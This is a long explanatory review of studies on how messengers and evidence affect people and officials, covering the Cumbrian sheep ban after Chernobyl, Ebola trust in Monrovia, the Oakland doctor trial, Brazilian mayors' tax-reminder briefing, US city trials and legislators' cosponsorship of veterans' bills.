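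People's response to extreme weather also depends on the remedy. Chinese internet users who had just lived through abnormal heat searched for ways to cope with it, but not for ways to limit climate change. Similarly, people who believe extreme weather is harming them personally are more likely to support policies for adapting to it. This is a correlation, but it fits the evidence on fear messages, where people responded more when they heard that the remedy worked. A town can protect itself by building a flood wall, but not by cutting its own emissions.

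### Information about remedies

Someone can accept everything scientists say about the climate and still oppose a carbon tax. They may doubt that it will reduce emissions, expect it to cost them too much, or think it unfair to poor families. More information about climate change does not address these objections. Campaigners seeking support for a particular policy have to address beliefs about that policy, including who pays for it and whether it works.

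People do have gaps in their knowledge of remedies for climate change. Sinclair and colleagues report that people tend to prefer low-impact actions such as recycling to high-impact ones such as flying less, and misjudge how much energy different actions save. People who want to help may therefore choose actions that make little difference. Filling these gaps could direct them to more effective actions, even if it didn't persuade anyone else to act.

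However, information about remedies can also be poorly chosen. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote calculators that estimate a person's carbon footprint, the emissions their way of life causes. Sinclair and colleagues point out that the oil company British Petroleum developed this approach and that there is little evidence it works. They add that too much attention to personal footprints could make government action seem less urgent. A campaign might then get people to drive less while weakening their support for policies that would cut emissions further.

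### Changing what households do

Education had a similarly modest effect in trials of household behaviour. In the review by Albarracín and colleagues, its effect on behaviour that limits climate change was only d = 0.09. If 30% of households would have taken an energy-saving step without education, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 33% or 34%.

Outside such trials, knowledge is also only weakly correlated with action. Albarracín and colleagues report a correlation of 0.14 between knowledge of climate change and adapting to it, which includes moving house and supporting environmentally friendly policies. For recycling, where the knowledge is closer to the task, the correlation is 0.20, so knowledge still accounts for only about 4% of the variation in recycling.

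## Who gives the warning: sheep farmers, Ebola and doctors

People who can't measure radiation or see a virus have to rely on someone else's word, so their response to a warning depends partly on the messenger, the person or body that delivers it. Trust in a messenger combines judgements about competence (whether they know the subject), honesty (whether they say what they believe) and shared interest (whether they want what is good for the listener). Listeners may rate a messenger highly on one of these and poorly on another. For example, a factory's chemist may know more than anyone about what comes out of its chimney, but the neighbours may still doubt her because the factory pays her.

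### Caesium on the Cumbrian fells

In early May 1986, about a week after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air over upland Britain. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and in other upland areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and the last farms were not released from it until 2012.

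Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. In May, officials had found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the amount in their bodies halves about every 12 days. A lamb that started at 1,500 would therefore be down to about 450 after three weeks.

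This calculation holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists assumed it would, because they relied on research on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. But the soil of the fells, the open hills where the sheep graze, is acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in it. Roots carried the caesium into new grass, and the sheep ate it again. Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that researchers had studied peaty soils before, but only for physical properties such as erosion. The mistake became clear over the next two years.

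Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farmers have very little valley grass, and they sell their lambs in late summer and autumn partly because it runs out. One farmer told Wynne's team that the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days". Some farmers who followed the advice found that contamination hadn't fallen and that they had lost their right to compensation by not selling in time.

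The scientists also ignored what farmers knew about sheep. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, they spread different amounts of it on fenced plots and put sheep in each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

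By then many farmers also doubted officials' claim that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The most persistent contamination lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. As evidence for Chernobyl, scientists cited the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in older material from Sellafield. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't accept this, many talked about the secrecy surrounding the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought the farmers were changing the subject.

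The farmers were giving a reason, and a fairly good one. Suppose a farmer thinks at first that there is a 50% chance that officials are careful, in which case 90% of their confident statements are right, and a 50% chance that they are overconfident, in which case only half are. She should put the chance that their next statement is right at 70%. If they then get two in a row wrong, she should lower the chance that they are careful to about 4%, and the chance that their next statement is right to about 52%. These figures are invented, but officials had been wrong twice, about whether the fallout would matter and about how long the ban would last, and they hadn't admitted to a serious mistake.

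This reasoning has a weak point, since scientists who misjudge how caesium moves through peat may still be good at measuring isotopes. But the farmers' suspicion was partly right. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium they observed came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before 1986, officials had none.

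Farmers trusted some scientists more than others. According to Nisbet, they came to trust the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body whose scientists lived in the area, spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty. They also worked well with the teams who tested their sheep, helping with the measurements and discussing the results, but they continued to mistrust central government. Nisbet's account is partly an insider's, because Nisbet took part in later research on alternatives to the restrictions. But it fits Wynne's interviews, in which farmers scorned false certainty more than ignorance. One farmers' union representative joked that there might be hope for the future when a scientist says he doesn't know.

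### Ebola in Monrovia

The Cumbrian farmers had to obey the ban whether or not they believed the scientists, so their case shows more about belief than behaviour. Liberia's government depended much more on voluntary cooperation during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. It asked people to avoid touching each other, stay away from gatherings and let health workers bury or cremate their dead. Many Liberians had long experience of corruption and state violence. In a later survey, 38% said they had believed at the start of the epidemic that Ebola was a lie to attract foreign aid.

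Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, surveyed 1,572 adults in the capital, Monrovia, in December 2014 and early January 2015. Only 24% said they trusted the government. The researchers scored each person's trust from 0 to 6, using questions about the government's capacity and integrity, and compared people with the lowest and highest scores after adjusting for differences such as education, income and neighbourhood.

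| Response | Least trust | Most trust |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the ban on public gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Kept chlorinated water at home for washing hands | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Used hand sanitiser daily | 43% | 50% |
| Supported the night-time curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Supported burial by health workers | 49% | 63% |

All these differences except the one for hand sanitiser were statistically significant. Yet people who distrusted the government knew as much about Ebola as those who trusted it. They were no more likely to think that the virus spreads through the air or that salt water cures it, and they could name slightly more of the ways it spreads. So a lack of this knowledge can't explain why they took fewer precautions. In terms of the steps from warning to action, they had understood the message but may not have believed the people who gave it.

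Blair and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. People who trust the government may be more willing to tell an interviewer that they obey it. Causation may also run the other way, because people who had suffered in the epidemic trusted the government less, especially those who had seen bodies uncollected in the street. Trusting whoever endorses a precaution is also not enough to make people take it. International aid organisations also urged people to comply, and 73% of respondents trusted them, but those who did were no more likely to take precautions than those who didn't.

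In *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020), the same team used the same survey to evaluate a government campaign. The Ministry of Health had first sent its own staff door to door, but residents met them with disbelief and sometimes violence. Rumours spread that the government was sending strangers to poison wells. Officials then recruited volunteers from the neighbourhoods, trained them for a day or two and gave them T-shirts or badges. The volunteers explained the symptoms, told residents where to get care and urged them to follow the rules.

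In the survey, 40% of people said government health workers had visited them. Compared with people in the same neighbourhood who reported no visit, they were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the Ministry of Health, 10 points more likely to use hand sanitiser daily and 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers. They were 10 points less likely to have attended a public gathering in the previous two weeks. They also knew somewhat more about Ebola. They were no more likely to think the ministry could provide good health care, so the visits seem to have improved its reputation for honesty and good intentions more than for competence.

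Nobody assigned the visits at random, but Tsai and colleagues argue that chance largely determined which homes the volunteers reached, since they tried to visit every household but couldn't get to them all. The team interviewed 610 of the same people again in March 2015. Those who had been more trusting or compliant in December were no more likely to have had a visit since then. Sanitiser use rose 12 points more among people who had been visited than among the others, and trust in the ministry rose 10 points more, though the second result is less certain. These findings make it less likely that volunteers called on people who were already cooperative. They don't rule out that something else changed for the visited people at the same time, or that people who had talked to a volunteer felt more pressure to give the approved answers.

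The evidence that local volunteers did better than officials is weaker still. The survey compared people who had a visit with people who didn't, but it didn't compare visits from neighbours with visits from ministry staff. Only 30% of those who reported a visit already knew any of the visitors. The case for local messengers rests on the failure of the earlier visits and on about 80 interviews. The earlier visits took place when fewer people believed that Ebola was real, and the interviews were mostly with people involved in the campaign, who had reason to think well of it.

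The interviews suggest how a distrusted government might gain credibility through local volunteers. Being local wasn't enough, since residents insulted the volunteers, threw stones at them and accused them of profiting from Ebola. Volunteers responded by giving out their phone numbers and showing people where they lived. One pointed to the slippers he still wore as evidence that he wasn't being paid to betray his neighbours. Tsai and colleagues conclude that residents believed the volunteers because they could watch them and punish any who lied. Economists call this kind of openness a costly signal, an act that a dishonest person would find too risky to imitate.

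### Black patients and doctors in Oakland

Researchers have to assign messengers at random to test their effect directly. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, did this at a clinic they set up in Oakland, California. They recruited Black men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them free health checks and $50 for attending. The results come from 637 men and 14 male doctors, six of whom were Black.

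Each man sat alone with a tablet showing the name and photograph of his randomly assigned doctor. He chose which of four checks he wanted and whether to have a flu shot. Then he met the doctor, who encouraged him to have all five services, and he could change his choices. The table shows the percentage of men with a non-Black doctor who chose each service, and how many percentage points higher the figure was with a Black doctor.

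| Service | Non-Black doctor, before meeting | Difference with Black doctor | Non-Black doctor, after meeting | Difference with Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | +2.5 | 72% | +10.7 |
| Body mass index | 50% | +2.3 | 60% | +16.1 |
| Diabetes test | 37% | +5.0 | 42% | +20.4 |
| Cholesterol test | 35% | +1.0 | 36% | +25.6 |
| Flu shot | 20% | −0.9 | 18% | +10.0 |

The flu shot percentages are for men who were offered no extra payment for choosing the shot, while the differences are averages across all the men.

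The photograph made no detectable difference, so the men don't seem to have disliked the idea of a non-Black doctor. The doctor's race made a difference once the men and doctors talked. Non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have their blood pressure and weight checked, but hardly changed demand for the cholesterol test, which required a finger prick. Black doctors raised demand for that test from about 36% to about 62%.

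With so few doctors, one or two very persuasive ones could produce a gap like this, so Alsan and colleagues calculated how large the gap would be for each of the 3,003 ways of choosing six doctors out of 14. Only 2.3% of these groupings gave a larger gap for cholesterol than the real one, and the figures for diabetes and flu shots were below 5%. The figures for blood pressure and body mass index were 25% and 22%, so those differences could easily be due to chance. The results also held up when they left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one.

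Random assignment shows that the Black doctors in this study persuaded more of these men, but not that their race was the reason. They might have been better doctors, although the two groups had similar experience and did about equally well on medical exam questions, and patients rated them equally highly. Twelve clients who weren't African American were less likely to accept the more invasive services from Black doctors. One would expect the opposite if those doctors were better at persuading everyone, though 12 people are too few to prove much.

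Alsan and colleagues think the men communicated better with Black doctors. Men with a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health matters, though this estimate is imprecise. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, only about half chose a doctor of their own race as the most qualified, but nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men chose one as the doctor who would best understand their concerns. Shared experience seems to matter more here than doubts about competence.

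The services were also free, and the doctor could provide them on the spot, so a man who changed his mind had almost nothing left to do. Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could reduce the gap between Black and white men in deaths from heart disease by 19%. For this estimate, they assume that men with bad results would follow the recommended treatment, which the trial didn't test.

### Doctors' messages about COVID-19

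Most people never get a personal consultation about a new danger, so researchers tested recorded messages from doctors as a substitute. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned more than 18,000 Black and white Americans without a college degree to watch either Black or white doctors talking about COVID-19 or videos on general health topics. The COVID-19 videos reduced gaps in people's knowledge by about 11%. People who saw them also reported slightly safer behaviour, but that difference could have been due to chance. The effects were similar whether the doctor was Black or white.

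Doctors' messages can still change behaviour a little. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, tested Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses asked Americans to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. In counties randomly assigned to a more intensive campaign, the distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point more than elsewhere. The share who left home on the holiday itself didn't change. Recorded infections were about 3.5% lower in the postcode areas the campaign targeted. The trial didn't compare doctors and nurses with other messengers, so the same request from a teacher or a footballer might have worked as well.

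The vaccination trials are consistent with this. The Californian text message that cited doctors' advice did about as well as any other reminder. The more successful Czech charts showed the views of thousands of doctors, so people didn't have to trust any one doctor.

The Oakland and video results may differ because a patient can talk back to a doctor in the room. He can mention a rumour about flu shots and get an answer. Alsan and colleagues quote a patient whose doctor talked him out of "conspiracy theories" in this way. A video can match a viewer's race but can't respond to his doubts. Another possible explanation is that Oakland's doctors offered a test on the spot, while the videos asked for weeks of caution. No trial has separated these explanations by giving the same patients the same offer in person and on video.

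### Does trust cause acceptance?

Surveys regularly find that people who trust the authorities in charge of a hazard are less worried about it and more willing to accept it. Trust may lead to acceptance, which is the obvious interpretation, or result from it. Someone who trusts the food regulator may accept genetically modified food because they believe its assurances. But someone who already likes the idea of modified food may think well of a regulator who approves it, and someone who dislikes the idea may conclude that the regulator is careless or corrupt.

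Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared these explanations in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, using three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food. They concluded that trust was more an expression of people's general attitude to the food than a cause of it. Because the data were correlational, they could show which explanation fitted better but could not establish the direction of cause. Most people in Britain had little direct experience of how regulators handled modified food, so they may have judged the regulator by the product.

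The Cumbrian farmers had plenty of evidence to judge by. They had an economic interest in believing that Sellafield was not the source of the contamination, since a long-standing local source would have been worse for their trade, but many suspected it anyway because of how the authorities had behaved. Their distrust doesn't seem to have come from what they wanted to believe. Wynne would also object to treating trust as a fixed quantity that a survey can measure. Some farmers with relatives working at Sellafield kept their doubts private, so a questionnaire might have recorded them as undecided.

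The Oakland trial is the best evidence that changing the messenger can change behaviour. It doesn't show that trust was the reason, because the researchers measured the men's medical mistrust before the visit but not whether the doctor reduced it. One result suggests that trust may have played a part. Among the 50 men who had said they would "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them, the advantage of Black doctors for the more invasive services was 14 points larger than among the men who trusted doctors completely.

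### Why trust programmes rank low

Trust sometimes matters a great deal, but programmes to make institutions more trustworthy did poorly in the review by Albarracín and colleagues, with an average odds ratio of 1.27. The increase for the cholesterol test in Oakland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9. Part of the gap may be noise, because the review's average changed a lot between versions and the Oakland figure is the largest of five from a trial with 14 doctors.

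The two figures also measure different things. A programme to improve an institution's reputation has to make people trust it more, and that trust then has to change what they do, with some of the effect lost at each step. If Poortinga and Pidgeon are right, greater trust may not change behaviour at all for some hazards. The Oakland researchers gave each man a particular doctor to talk to and an immediate choice to make, without trying to improve his opinion of the medical profession.

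Institutions may also be trying to fix the wrong problem. *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne, 2006) accepts that the public often lacks scientific knowledge but argues that this does not explain its opposition to technologies such as nuclear power. According to Wynne, institutions that stopped blaming ignorance began to blame a lack of trust, and tried to restore it with more information about themselves. In the fieldwork Wynne cites, people wanted officials to admit that there might be surprises, to have a plan for dealing with them, and to answer for the purposes behind a new technology. A publicity campaign does not provide these things. The Cumbrian scientists who gained farmers' trust did so by working with them for years.

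Greater trust also helps only people held back by distrust, and not, for example, a man who trusts his doctor but can't afford a day off work. Even in Oakland, money had more effect than the messenger on whether men got a flu shot. An offer of $5 for choosing the shot, which some men saw on the tablet, raised the share who ended up getting one by 22 percentage points, about twice the effect of a Black doctor.

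## Research evidence given to Brazilian mayors and US cities

Persuading a mayor can affect far more people than persuading a patient to take a cholesterol test. One briefing could change what thousands of people receive, provided that the mayor believes the evidence and has the staff and money to act on it. Researchers have tested whether officials act once they learn that a policy works, using evidence about preschool programmes and tax letters rather than hazards.

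Brazil is a good place for such tests because each of its 5,570 municipalities has a directly elected mayor with wide powers over policy. The municipalities run preschools, basic health care and sanitation, and collect some of their own taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reached these mayors through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body whose conferences attract thousands of local officials.

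### What officials would pay for a research finding

In the first of two experiments, 764 officials spent about half an hour on a tablet during conference breaks in 2017 and 2018. Almost half were mayors, and the rest were deputy mayors, heads of municipal departments and local councillors. They read about early childhood programmes and estimated how much one would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average estimate of 0.42 standard deviations was optimistic, since an extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain in test scores of about 0.2.

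The researchers then offered each official the result of a randomised trial from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole. Officials had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result. They stated the most tickets they would give up, and the tablet drew a number at random. Anyone who had offered more than that number gave up only the number drawn and saw the result. It made sense to answer honestly, because a low offer saved no tickets and could stop an official from seeing a result they wanted.

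Officials offered 45 tickets on average, and 99% offered something. Hjort and colleagues let some officials trade tickets for gift cards, and used these trades to value 45 tickets at about US$36, less than 1% of a mayor's monthly pay. Officials offered about 9% more for the results of large trials than of small ones, but no more for trials in Jamaica and Colombia than for the American ones. The offers may exaggerate demand for research, because the researchers, not a municipal budget, supplied the tickets, and officials interested in education may have been more willing to take part.

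Most of the drawn prices were zero, so 80–90% of officials saw a result however little they had offered. They then re-estimated the effect in their own municipality. On average, they gave the trial about a third of the weight and their earlier opinion two-thirds. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 and then read about a trial that found 0.1 would typically lower the estimate to 0.3. Those who saw the large American trial, which had found a small effect, lowered their estimates by 0.07 on average, and those who saw the Jamaican trial raised theirs by 0.10.

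Individual officials differed widely from the averages. Twenty-eight per cent didn't change their estimates, 15% moved away from the trial's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this comes from the tablet recording answers in steps of 0.1. If an official expected 0.4, read about a trial that found 0.5 and gave it a third of the weight, their new estimate would be 0.43, which rounds back to 0.4. The true share who ignored the evidence may therefore be well below 28%. Nearly all of them had also been willing to pay for a result, which suggests they didn't think research was worthless.

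Officials gave more weight to larger trials, but the increase was smaller than a simple statistical model implies. In that model, the weight on a trial relative to one's earlier opinion should rise in proportion to the number of people in the trial. The Colombian trial was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, but its relative weight was only 1.8 times as high. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a Brazilian mayor may doubt that a Colombian programme would work the same way at home, and a larger sample in Colombia wouldn't settle that doubt.

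Hjort and colleagues also found that officials who became more optimistic about the programmes because of the trials offered more tickets for practical advice on running one. The evidence therefore raised their interest in the policy as well as their estimates, at least during the few minutes of the experiment.

### Do officials weigh evidence well?

The Brazilian officials responded to bad news about as readily as to good news. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reported a different result among people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants included programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, employees of aid agencies, and researchers. Each assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a development programme, read some results, and then assigned probabilities again. This measured how certain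 people were, which the Brazilian experiment had not done.

The government staff expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants changed their expectations more when new results were good news. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, so they didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. Together, these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, given their starting beliefs and the evidence. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% too narrow.

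Vivalt and Coville presented the new results as replications or otherwise interchangeable studies, so doubts about whether a programme would work elsewhere can't easily explain these errors. Researchers showed much the same biases as government staff, which suggests that the two groups began with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence. The biases also depended on presentation, as people took better account of a result's precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

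It's hard to say why the Brazilian experiment found no bias towards good news. The participants had different jobs, and the Brazilian estimate for large trials was too imprecise to rule out a modest bias.

Officials can also understand that one programme does more good than another and still value the two almost equally. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government officials to value programmes with different effects. When a programme's impact rose by 10%, officials valued it only about 3.3% more. At that rate, they would value a programme with twice the impact about 26% more. Officials responded more to differences in impact when they had one of two aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. With an aid, doubling the impact would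 raise the valuation by about 44%.

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government evaluation team, reports in *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* that 192 federal employees from 22 agencies took part. *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a World Bank blog post, reports that those who said they had more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the others. Members of the public were less sensitive than the officials. Knowing about evaluation therefore seems to matter less than having the figures in an easily comparable form.

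*What policymakers want* (2026), a newer experiment by the People Lab, asks participants to compare two programmes and say which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use. The researchers vary the type of study, from a focus group to a randomised experiment, as well as its size and whether the description mentions costs. This design can separate the effect of each feature, but recommending a programme in a survey does not commit anyone to running it.

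### A 45-minute session on tax letters

The second experiment by Hjort and colleagues measured whether municipalities changed what they did. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors gathered for a conference in Brasília. The researchers randomly assigned 1,818 of them to two groups and invited the 881 in one group, by email and text message, to a session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 could attend the rest of the conference.

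The session was about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. An experienced local presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, showed an example of a letter and described the results of several trials. In one trial in Peru, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The presentation took 30 minutes, followed by 15 minutes for questions, and mayors left with a printed summary.

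Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended, compared with fewer than 1% of those not invited. Some invited mayors who did not attend never saw the invitation, because the organisers had outdated contact details for them. Attending also took time that mayors could have spent networking or going to other sessions.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were using some form of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

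The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and relies on what officials said over the telephone. But answers from finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave almost the same result.

### Being invited and attending

The 10.3 points are the effect of attending, not of being invited. Comparing mayors who attended with those who didn't would be misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have adopted the letters anyway. The random invitation avoids this problem only if the researchers compare everyone they invited, including the mayors who stayed away, with everyone they didn't invite.

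That comparison gives a difference of about four percentage points. To estimate the effect of attending, the researchers assumed that an invitation changed nothing for mayors who ignored it. For example, if inviting 1,000 mayors led 400 more to attend and 40 more municipalities to adopt reminders, all 40 would have to come from those 400, so the effect of attending would be 40 out of 400, or 10 percentage points.

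The assumption isn't perfect, because the researchers later emailed the written summary to invited mayors who had stayed away. Few clicked on the link, but some may have read it. If the summary persuaded any of them, its effect on their municipalities would be wrongly counted as an effect of the session.

An organisation deciding whether to hold such sessions can expect about four extra municipalities to adopt the measure for every 100 mayors it invites, if attendance is similar. The larger figure, for the effect of attending, is a better guide to how mayors respond when they hear the evidence. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, well above the average of 1.11 for interventions on knowledge in the review by Albarracín and colleagues. The mayors learned about one specific measure that they could adopt themselves, whereas much of the information behind that average was general instruction.

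### What changed the mayors' policy?

Hjort and colleagues think the research findings changed policy by changing mayors' beliefs about the letters. More than a year later, officials in municipalities whose mayors had attended the session gave estimates of the letters' effect about 20% closer to the figure presented there. This was true of finance staff as well as mayors, so the information seems to have spread within the town hall.

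The researchers also discuss other explanations. Mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, although a third of the comparison group already used some kind of reminder. The session may have made tax collection seem more urgent, but attending had no effect on whether municipalities offered taxpayers financial incentives, another common way to get people to pay. The letters may also have displaced some other useful policy. That would reduce the benefit to the town, but the session would still have changed policy.

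A plain recommendation might have worked just as well, and this is the hardest alternative to rule out. Every mayor who attended heard the evidence and saw the example letter in a session that a body they trusted organised with researchers from well-known universities. Testing this alternative would take a third group of mayors who received the same letter and advice without any research results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a briefing can change policy, but weaker evidence that the trial results caused the change.

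### What 30 US cities did with their own trials

If officials fail to adopt good policies because they lack evidence, cities that run their own trials should have little trouble using the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested new versions of letters, postcards, emails and text messages, such as a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

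When the researchers contacted the departments in 2021 and 2022, they found that cities had gone on to use a tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), even though the conditions for using the results were unusually good. City staff had helped to design the messages and had received a short, non-technical report on the results. The messages were also cheap and had already passed legal and political checks.

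| Comparison | Adoption in first group | Adoption in second group |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit in the trial / statistically significant benefit | 25% | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects / largest third | 17% | 38% |
| Smaller cities / larger cities | 22% | 32% |
| Original staff had left / at least one remained | 19% | 33% |
| New message / message the city already sent | 12% | 67% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version that had shown no benefit as one with a statistically significant benefit. They adopted versions with large effects more often, but with only 73 trials, that difference could be due to chance.

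By far the best predictor of whether a city adopted a tested message was whether it had already been sending a message of that kind before the trial. Cities adopted a tested version in 14 of 21 cases when they had, and in 6 of 52 when the message was new. They dropped two new messages that had raised responses by more than 20 percentage points.

Before publishing the results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers, government workers and staff of similar behavioural science teams, to predict them. The average guess for overall adoption was close, at 32%. But the forecasters expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, when the real advantage was 55. Government workers came closest, but still guessed 22. The forecasters also expected effect size to matter more than it did, predicting adoption of 13% for the smallest third of effects and 49%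 for the largest.

### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city has to decide whether to send a message before it chooses the wording. A city that already posts a monthly notice about unpaid fines only has to change the template, while one that set up a text message just for the trial needs someone to keep sending it. Cities that did not adopt a new message almost always sent nothing, rather than going back to different wording.

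The researchers did not randomly assign which cities had existing messages, so something else could explain the gap. The gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage costs are not the reason. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it can't simply reflect well-run cities having more existing messages. After they controlled for effect size, policy area and other features, the gap was about 60 points. Differences between departments could still explain part of it.

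Evidence seems to have mattered more when inertia was not an obstacle. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 45% of the others. These percentages come from very few trials, but they suggest that cities could tell good results from poor ones and acted on them when that was easy.

A shortage of information doesn't explain the low adoption. Years later, city staff recalled their trial's result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where the researchers could check. When asked what would help adoption most, officials chose having decision-makers make it a priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. One official explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so it became a lower priority if a manager didn't expect it.

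The versions the cities adopted produced an average gain of 0.9 percentage points. The average gain would have been 2.7 points if the cities had adopted every version that did better and the effects had lasted.

### Why the two results are compatible

A briefing changed policy in Brazil, while US cities did not act on many of their own findings. The results are consistent because information was missing only in Brazil. Many of the mayors briefed there didn't know how well reminder letters worked, and they had the authority to set priorities and order the letters. The American staff already knew their results, but often needed a manager to make the work a priority.

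Most of the mayors who attended probably didn't adopt reminders either. If they were otherwise typical, adoption in their municipalities rose from about 32% to 42%, so the session led about 15% of the municipalities that wouldn't otherwise have sent reminders to send them. US cities kept a similar share, 12%, of the new messages they tested, though that figure measures adoption after a test rather than the effect of a briefing. Both figures are low, even though the messages were cheap and politically uncontroversial.

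Inertia may also have affected the Brazilian result. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of municipalities already sending a letter to use the recommended wording, but only about 3% of the others to start sending a letter with that wording. The 42% estimate is very uncertain, and a different model, in which some municipalities adopted the letter and its wording together, fits the data about as well.

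Projects funded by the US government's aid agency show a similar pattern. In a study by Kremer and colleagues that DellaVigna and colleagues cite, innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to become widely used as those that had to build one. Using an existing network may also have been cheaper, so inertia may not be the only reason.

Reminder letters are easy to adopt after a briefing because they cost little, offend few people and bring in money. An early childhood programme is harder to adopt because it needs buildings, teachers and a permanent budget. The Brazilian officials were willing to pay for evidence about such programmes and changed their minds when they saw it, but Hjort and colleagues didn't test whether any municipality then started one.

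## Information given to legislators

A mayor can often change a tax letter alone, but a legislator has one vote among dozens or hundreds and needs colleagues to agree before anything becomes law. Researchers have looked for four effects of information on legislators. Legislators may notice the information (attention), say they accept it (stated belief), or use it in bills, speeches and social media posts (language). They may also vote for a bill or cosponsor it, which means publicly adding their names to a colleague's bill. Information that has one of these effects doesn't necessarily have the next.

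It is fairly easy to get legislators to look at research. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which legislators looked at more of the research emailed to them when the message used emotional or threatening language, or mentioned their own state. But it adds that nobody knew whether this changed how legislators used research.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

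*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tests whether information changes cosponsorship. Zelizer ran the test while interning for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group in an unnamed US state legislature. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills meant to help veterans, then explained those four in a one-on-one meeting. All 76 agreed to meet, and 74 did so in person.

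Each legislator also got a one-page report on every assigned bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. For example, one bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the limit on course hours for a public scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

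The table compares the bills that legislators heard about in a briefing with the bills they didn't. The last row is calculated from Zelizer's figures.

| Outcome | No briefing | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored, all 16 bills | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Cosponsored, one flawed bill | 78% | 62% |
| Voted for the flawed bill | 93% | 76% |
| Cosponsored, the other 15 bills | 3.6% | 9.9% |

Zelizer describes the overall result as a 60% increase in cosponsorship. Adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the increase was 5.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). The 304 explanations of bills led to about 16 extra cosponsorships.

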